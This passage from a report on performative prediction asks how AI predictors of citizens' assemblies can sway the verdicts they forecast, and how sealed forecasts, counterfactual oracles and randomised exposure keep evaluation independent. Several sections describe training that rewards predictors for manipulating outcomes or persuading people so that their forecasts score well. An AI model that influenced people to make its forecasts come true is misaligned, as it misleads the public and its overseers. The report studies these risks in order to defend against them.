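Thresholds are common enough to limit the usefulness of the 2020 theorem. For example, a doctor who treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff creates a sudden jump in outcomes there. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the theorem's restrictions on influence "patently false in practice". Even where reactions are smooth, strong influence can make a single stable predictor very hard to find. Theorists have shown that the general problem belongs to a class with no known efficient method.

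The solution is to keep several predictors and draw one at random for each use. Such a mixture is stable if no single predictor would have fitted the combined data better. Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture always exists, however people react, and that developers can find one with few releases. The number of releases grows roughly as d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of adjustable values in the predictor and ε is how far the mixture may fall short of perfect stability. Earlier methods needed far more releases when ε was small.

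For the assembly that contradicts its forecasts, the developers could publish a figure just under 50% in 40% of cases and exactly 50% in the rest. The verdicts would be 62% after the lower forecast and 42% after the higher one, averaging 50%, so no fixed forecast would have fitted the results better. But each published forecast would still miss its own verdict by 12 or 8 points, and the average verdict would be 2 points below the unexposed 52%. Mixing forecasts this way would stop the otherwise endless retraining, but it would not show what assemblies would conclude without seeing a forecast.

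It would also be expensive, because each release here requires at least one assembly, whereas Farina and Perdomo had in mind a social media platform that can release a new model a few dozen times a year. Their theorem also assumes that the training error is convex in the model's adjustable values, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Simple statistical models can satisfy this assumption, but a language model with billions of adjustable values does not.

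### Influence that lasts

So far, this report has assumed that earlier forecasts haven't affected the opinions of each new assembly's members. The standard theory makes the same assumption, in that releasing a given predictor produces the same data whenever it is released. But past events affect public opinion. Newspapers report verdicts, governments act on them, and future members form their views after both have happened.

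In this variant of the retraining example, α is still 0.5, but half of the difference between the observed and unexposed verdicts persists in public opinion until the next assembly.

| Round | Verdict without exposure in that round | Forecast | Observed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 59% | 56% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 58.25% | 57.5% | 57.9% |
| Eventually | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The forecast and the verdict converge at 58% instead of 62%. A separate assembly kept away from the predictor in a later round would also reach about 58%. The developers would then have good evidence that their forecast was right, although it would be right about a public that the predictor had helped to change. Detecting the 4-point drop would require a deliberation held before the predictor was introduced, or one in a place its influence never reached.

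Half is a very large share to persist, since few people change their minds because a hundred strangers changed theirs. If only 5% persisted, the total loss would be about 0.6 points. A single wrong forecast therefore does limited damage, because its error shrinks with every round.

A slanted briefing has no such limit. Suppose the predictor's briefings always lower support by 6 points, whatever the forecast, and that 5% of the effect persists. Unexposed opinion then falls by 0.3 points every round. After ten assemblies it is 3 points lower, and the observed verdict is another 6 points below that. The retrained forecast misses each new verdict by only 0.3 points, so developers could easily take this for a slow change in public opinion that their predictor was tracking well.

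### Rewarding forecasts for coming true

Ordinary retraining fits the next forecast to the assembly's verdict, which it treats as fixed, so it doesn't reward the predictor for having influenced that verdict. But training that selects predictors by their later success can reward this influence, even if the developers never intended it.

The difference affects even simple forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues analyse an event whose probability rises with the forecast, and their formulas can be applied to an assembly's verdict on a proposal. Suppose the assembly has a 62% probability of endorsing the proposal when the forecast is 50%, and each point above 50% in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to that probability.

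| What the developers aim for | Forecast | Actual probability of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| The probability without any influence | 62% | 65% |
| A stable forecast | 66% | 66% |
| The lowest squared error after publication | 74% | 68% |

The last forecast overstates even the probability it helped create. It scores best because a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict, which raises its score by more than the exaggeration lowers it.

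*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when a learning system will discover such opportunities. Leike later proposed simulated assemblies. The paper distinguishes an incentive that exists from one that the training procedure reveals. A recommender might score better if it drove away users whose clicks are hard to predict. But if training optimizes only the current click, the incentive stays hidden because the recommender never learns that driving those users away would raise its score.

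To find out which procedures keep it hidden, the researchers built very simple tests. In one, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A program that always cooperates therefore earns more over time than one that always defects, but the researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward. It should therefore defect, and under plain training it nearly always learned to.

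Adding population-based training, a method that trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, often changed the result. By the time the method compared scores, a copy that happened to cooperate had benefited from its own earlier choice, so it was more likely to survive. Large populations and frequent comparisons made cooperation more common. The selection favoured copies that influenced their own future, though none did so deliberately. Even without this kind of selection, another standard method, Q-learning, ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

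The researchers then simulated a news recommender whose choice of articles affected readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but also produced faster and larger changes in who used the service and what they liked. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, perhaps because less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit the opportunity to change their audience. The researchers designed the simulated readers to be impressionable, so the results are evidence only about training methods.

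An assembly programme could reproduce the problem by holding an ordinary competition between predictors. Suppose developers test several, let each write the briefing for its own assemblies, and keep the one with the smallest measured error. One predictor is wrong by 6 points and has an α of 0.1, so its measured error is 5.4 points. Another is wrong by 12 points but writes more persuasive briefings, with an α of 0.6, so its measured error is 4.8 points. The developers keep the second, although it forecasts less accurately, and if they repeat the competition with variants of it, they will tend to select for persuasion again.

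One response is to penalise misreporting. Chan adds an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further their report is from the probability the event would have had without the forecast. If that probability is 62%, α = 0.5 and the scoring rule is quadratic, a moderate penalty lowers the best-scoring forecast from 100% to 68%, and doubling the penalty lowers it to 65%, but it never reaches 62%. Paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the penalty alone would make honesty the best strategy, but the auditor has to know the uninfluenced probability, which developers don't know.

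Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from its influence went to another learner. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. For assemblies, it would mean sending each predictor to a new city after every verdict. The method assumes that the copies don't affect each other, but cities in the same country share newspapers, politicians and national debates.

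Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding the incentive doesn't prevent influence, because a predictor with no reason to change opinions may still change them by accident. They prefer this to training a system to keep people's preferences fixed, because people should be free to change their minds after hearing good arguments. A predictor rewarded for keeping opinions unchanged would have a reason to write briefings that persuade nobody, which would defeat the purpose of holding an assembly.

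## Sealed forecasts and randomised exposure as ways to keep the check independent

The auditor in Chan's scheme needs to know how likely an event would have been if nobody had seen the forecast. The simplest way to find out is to hide the forecast and wait for the result. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based a training method on this idea and called it the counterfactual oracle. Developers could adapt it to citizens' assemblies.

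### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle, in this sense, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. If training rewards its answers for coming true, it may learn to give self-confirming ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a procedure that avoids this:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives its answer.
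2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that nobody will read the answer. This is an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

reward = I × S(result, answer)

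where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error. An answer that people read earns nothing, however much it changes the result, and an answer that earns something can't change the result because nobody has read it. The best-scoring answer is what the result would be on average if nobody read the answer. Since the oracle answers before the draw, people get the same answer when there is no erasure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a diagram in which the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the incentive to influence it disappears.

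Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on 26 imaginary companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, so one that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A small neural network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones.

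The network had learned to predict correctly what the companies would earn without a forecast. To match the public result for the company in the example, it would have had to forecast 10.5, which is 4.5 more than the company would have earned without a forecast. Developers who judged the network by its public forecasts would therefore have rejected it because it gave the correct answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses to plan its answers. With this variant, developers wouldn't have to hide any real forecast from an assembly. But an imaginary erasure won't reveal errors in the system's model of the public, so developers who want to test the forecasts still have to seal some real ones.

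### Sealing the forecast of an assembly

Suppose developers record forecasts of how assemblies would vote on 500 questions, and a lottery then selects 20 of those questions for real assemblies. Those 20 forecasts stay sealed until the members have voted, while people can read the other 480 straight away. Because the lottery comes after the forecasts, developers can't put extra effort into the questions that real assemblies will vote on.

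The sealed record should contain the exact wording of each question, the version of the predictor, and the measure of error, so nobody can choose a more flattering comparison afterwards. Developers can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. If the record contained only a forecast, anyone could recover it by computing the codes for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to the record prevents this.

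Even when its forecast is hidden, the predictor must not write the briefing, condense the questions to experts, facilitate the tables or draft the recommendations, and neither may models with similar training data. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that after one oracle's answer is erased, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If two companies compete to forecast an assembly, the organisers therefore have to seal both forecasts.

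With no exposure, α is zero and the measured error equals the true error, apart from chance. In an assembly of 150 members, the share who support a proposal has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a perfect forecast could miss by 8 points.

Averaging over many assemblies helps, but only after a correction, because chance makes squared errors larger on average. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give one that applies here if members vote independently:

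corrected squared error = (v − f)² − v(1 − v) / (n − 1)

Here v is the observed share, f the forecast and n the number of members. If the forecast is 50% and 56% of 150 members vote in favour, the squared error is 36 in squared percentage points, and the correction removes about 16.5. The remaining 19.5 corresponds to an error of 4.4 points instead of 6. This estimate is very rough for a single assembly and can be negative, but the average over many assemblies is unbiased.

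### Randomising exposure to measure influence

A sealed forecast tests accuracy but doesn't show how much the forecast would have changed the vote if members had seen it. To measure that, organisers can hold parallel assemblies on the same question and randomly decide which forecast each one receives. In the linear model, the assemblies have the same unexposed verdict, so it cancels out when one verdict is subtracted from the other:

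α = (verdict A − verdict B) / (forecast A − forecast B)

If assemblies that see a forecast of 50% end at 56%, and those that see 80% end at 71%, α is 15/30, or 0.5. Putting this back into the model gives an unexposed verdict of 62%.

Some assemblies should also receive no forecast, because the linear model may be wrong. In the earlier threshold example, where forecasts below 50% led to a verdict of 42% and all others to 62%, forecasts of 40% and 70% would give an α of 0.67 and an apparent unexposed verdict of 46%. The correct figure is 52%, which researchers could learn only from the assemblies without a forecast.

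Telling an assembly a false forecast is hard to justify if its recommendation has real consequences. Organisers could instead get two genuine forecasts that differ, each from a separate predictor, and show each assembly one of them. When the exposure is a briefing or a facilitator, there is no number to vary, so organisers can compare assemblies that had the AI with assemblies that didn't, and report the difference in points. Converting that difference into α is unreliable when the forecast is close to the unexposed verdict, because it means dividing by the small and uncertain gap between them.

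The main difficulty is the number of people. Take a shift of 5.5 points, the size of the largest effect in the charity experiment. For a vote near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level requires about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.055² ≈ 1,300 members

in each arm, meaning each of the two sets of assemblies. That is nine assemblies of 150 per arm and eighteen altogether, which would cost millions of dollars at Leike's estimate of hundreds of thousands for one.

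Even this assumes that members vote independently of each other, although assemblies are meant to have members deliberate together. One persuasive speaker can sway a whole assembly, so results will vary between assemblies by more than the random selection of members would produce. If this extra variation has a standard deviation of 5 points, each arm needs 22 assemblies.

Surveying members before any exposure can reduce these numbers. An assembly may vote for a proposal mainly because its members already liked it, and adjusting for their first answers removes much of the variation this causes. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.7 between first and last answers, so the adjustment removes about half of the variation between individuals (0.7² = 0.49).

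| | Final vote only | Adjusted for a first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote independently | 9 assemblies per arm | 5 |
| Discussion adds differences of 5 points between assemblies | 22 | 18 |

The survey saves much less in the second row because people's first answers don't show who will be persuasive. Larger assemblies wouldn't help much either, since everyone in the room hears the same speaker.

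Widening the gap between forecasts lets an experiment estimate α equally precisely with fewer members. At an α of 0.14, as in Rothschild and Malhotra's poll experiment, forecasts 30 points apart would produce verdicts 4.2 points apart, and detecting this takes about 2,200 independent members per arm. Doubling the gap to 60 points reduces the number to about 560. But members may not believe an extreme forecast, and α would then be smaller than for ordinary forecasts.

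### Estimating influence from past forecasts

Developers may hope to avoid such demanding experiments by learning α from old records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when this is possible. The method trains a second model to predict each outcome from the features of the case and the forecast that people saw. If this works, developers can enter a different forecast and see what would have happened.

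It fails when the features completely determine the forecast and nothing is known about the form of the relationships. Suppose a predictor always repeats the result of an earlier opinion poll, and assemblies always vote in line with that poll. The records are equally consistent with assemblies that ignore the forecast and assemblies that follow it exactly, so α could be 0 or 1. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, because the poll and the forecast never differ.

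Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records do contain the answer:

- The forecast contains some randomness, for instance because developers add noise to protect privacy. Similar cases then receive different forecasts, as in an experiment.
- The predictor is more complex than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If support really rises in a straight line with age but the forecasts follow a curve, any trace of that curve in the verdicts must come from the forecasts.
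- The forecast has only a few possible values, such as "likely to pass" and "likely to fail". Cases just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a jump in the outcome at the cutoff measures the forecast's effect.

The second and third situations also require the forecast's effect to add to that of the features without interacting with it. In tests that combined real census data with simulated influence, the method worked in all three situations. When none of them applied, giving the second model the forecast made it worse at predicting what would happen under a new predictor.

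Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, which provides some randomness. But if the answers vary by 5 points and α is 0.14, the verdicts would differ by only 0.7 points, and detecting that would take about 80,000 independent members per arm. The method also assumes that a forecast affects only the case it is about, which fails if a newspaper's report on one assembly's forecast influences the next assembly.

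Cutoffs look more promising if developers publish many pass-or-fail forecasts. Even then, the comparison shows the effect only near the cutoff unless the assumption about adding effects holds. All these methods need records of the forecasts people saw, so organisers who don't keep these records can't estimate influence later.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A forecast sometimes influences the assembly through a decision that everyone can observe. If organisers read that a ban on oil boilers will fail, they may give it half an hour instead of a full session, and support drops. A predictor could avoid this problem with a conditional forecast, such as 55% support if the ban gets a full session and 40% if it gets half an hour. The organisers' decision then determines which number applies, but doesn't make that number wrong.

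Boeken and colleagues illustrate the idea with an epidemic. Suppose a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose restrictions that prevent them, while a forecast of few leads it to do nothing and infections rise. No single forecast can then be correct, but a pair of forecasts can be, one for infections with restrictions and one for infections without them.

They prove that, if developers know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. In the boiler example, conditioning on the number of minutes doesn't block every route if members also read the forecast in a newspaper. A subtler problem arises if organisers give more time to proposals that are already popular. The number of minutes is then also evidence of popularity, and the forecast can't easily separate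 that from the effect of a longer discussion.

Even when the condition blocks every route, ordinary scoring can reward a false forecast. Suppose organisers can choose between two programmes. An assembly has a 50% chance of endorsing the proposal under programme A and a 25% chance under programme B, and the organisers choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the predictor forecasts honestly, they choose A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the predictor reports 20% for A and 25% for B, they choose B, and the expected error falls to about 0.19 because the outcome is easier to predict. The organisers never run A, so they don't discover that its forecast was false.

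Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves this in general, and discuss several repairs. One rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the person who made it. In an assembly, that would reward forecasters for verdicts the organisers like, which is worse than the original problem. Another subtracts the error caused by unavoidable uncertainty, as the correction for sealed forecasts does, so the forecaster gains nothing by choosing an easier outcome. This requires several observations for each condition. A third chooses the programme partly at random and gives more weight to scores from rarely chosen programmes, so that a false forecast about A is sometimes tested.

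Subtracting the uncertainty fixes the incentive but doesn't make published forecasts evidence about unexposed assemblies.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to remove the incentive to influence from training. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument.

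The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the ideal answer to each question is the probability that follows from this data and a set of initial assumptions. Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its published answers. Developers also may not choose between versions by the errors they measure after release, so the rule would exclude a competition in which each predictor briefs its own assemblies and the one with the smallest measured error wins. A competition scored on sealed forecasts seems compatible with the rule's purpose, since those forecasts do not affect the assembly.

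Bengio and colleagues respond directly to the objection that a published prediction can change what it predicts. The predictor treats publication as an intervention, something that people do to the world, and can answer questions such as how an assembly would vote if the published forecast were 40%, or 70%. In principle it could also estimate the verdict without any forecast, and so its own α. Separate software, which they call the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

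q = predicted result if the published forecast is q

If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none qualifies, it can choose the one that comes closest to qualifying.

For an assembly, that choice may be political. In the example where the forecast changes how organisers plan the programme, both 42% and 62% are self-confirming, so choosing between them decides whether the proposal passes. Auditors could see how the scaffold chose, but the forecast would still have determined the verdict.

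*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a rule meant to remove this discretion. Under some conditions, including that people's reaction changes smoothly and never falls as the forecast rises, the rule gives an interval. The interval extends from the result when the system gives no information to the self-confirming answer reached by starting from that result and repeatedly updating the forecast. If a candidate has 60% support without a forecast and a mild bandwagon effect makes 62.5% self-confirming, the answer is 60% to 62.5%. Publishing an interval still influences people, which Heitzig accepts because people consult oracles in order to act on the answers.

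He also criticises counterfactual oracles, because their answers describe a world in which nobody reads them, and anyone who reads an answer is no longer in that world. This is a good objection if a company's founder wants to know whether her business will succeed after investors see the forecast. It is weaker for a stand-in for an assembly, since the developers want to know what people would conclude without the predictor. It becomes a good objection again if they decide that a forecast should describe opinion informed by the predictor.

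A forecaster with no incentive to influence the assembly can still influence it, as Krueger and colleagues also warned. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, and it doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. They also set out requirements for the system but have no finished method for preparing its data, so nobody can yet test the complete design on an assembly.

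The guarantee also covers only the predictor, not the systems people build with it. In LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note that further training, or the software around a predictive model, can easily give it goals. A chatbot that uses a disinterested predictor to find facts but learns from assembly members' ratings would have an incentive to please those members. *AI Safety* (2026) includes Scientist AI in a wider safety architecture that combines its assessments with partly independent controls. A sealed assembly could be one of those controls.

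Retraining the predictor can also bring the influence back, because Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to include what happened after earlier predictions. The new predictor can account for this if the records state which assemblies saw a forecast, but if it has only the verdicts, it may model the earlier predictor's influence as public opinion.

### Objections to sealed forecasts

A sealed forecast can't inform anyone until it is opened, but the lottery seals only a small sample, and organisers can open those a few weeks or months later. Some forecasts might also be safe to publish early. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. If 80% of members would support a proposal anyway, a shift of a few points can't make it fail, so a forecast that it will pass is fairly harmless. But the forecast itself may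 be developers' only evidence that support is near 80%.

Organisers can keep AI out of the meetings, but they can't stop members from asking a chatbot at home about carbon taxes. If the chatbot resembles the predictor, its arguments may move members towards the sealed forecast even though nobody has revealed it. Organisers could ask members of half the assemblies not to use chatbots and then compare the verdicts, but many members might ignore the request or not have used one anyway. Suppose the request reduces use from 30% of members to 10%, and chatbots raise support among their users by 5.5 points. Support would then differ by only 1.1 points between the two groups, which would take about 32,000 independent members in each group to detect.

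Asking members which tools they used would at least show how serious the problem might be, but comparing users with non-users wouldn't measure the effect, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Developers might instead decide that ordinary chatbot use is now part of how people form opinions, and forecast what assemblies would conclude when their members use chatbots. That standard is defensible if they adopt it in advance, but agreement with the forecast might again be partly due to the predictor's influence.

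Members might also guess the forecast. If the predictor is a public chatbot, anyone can ask it how the assembly will vote, so sealing the forecast does little. A private predictor is safer, but members could still infer the forecast from its published forecasts on similar questions. Organisers can check for this by asking members to guess the forecast at the start. Asking at the end would be less informative, because people who expect others to agree with them will guess something close to their own verdict, and an accurate forecast will also be close to that verdict.

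Finally, a few sealed checks may miss the questions that matter. The lottery helps, because its 20 questions are a random sample of the 500. If none of the sealed forecasts misses by more than 10 points, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all the forecasts would miss by that much. That still allows for almost 70 forecasts with errors that large, and one of them might concern the most important question. Organisers could give important questions a higher chance of being drawn and correct for this when calculating the average error. For a decision with very high stakes, it is safer to convene an assembly on that question.

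A random sample of questions represents only the list it came from. We can therefore learn little from twenty assemblies on housing and energy about how well a predictor handles the millions of small questions about chatbot replies that Leike had in mind, unless some of those questions also had a chance of reaching a real assembly. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that asking a counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure, when the oracle's answer is hidden.
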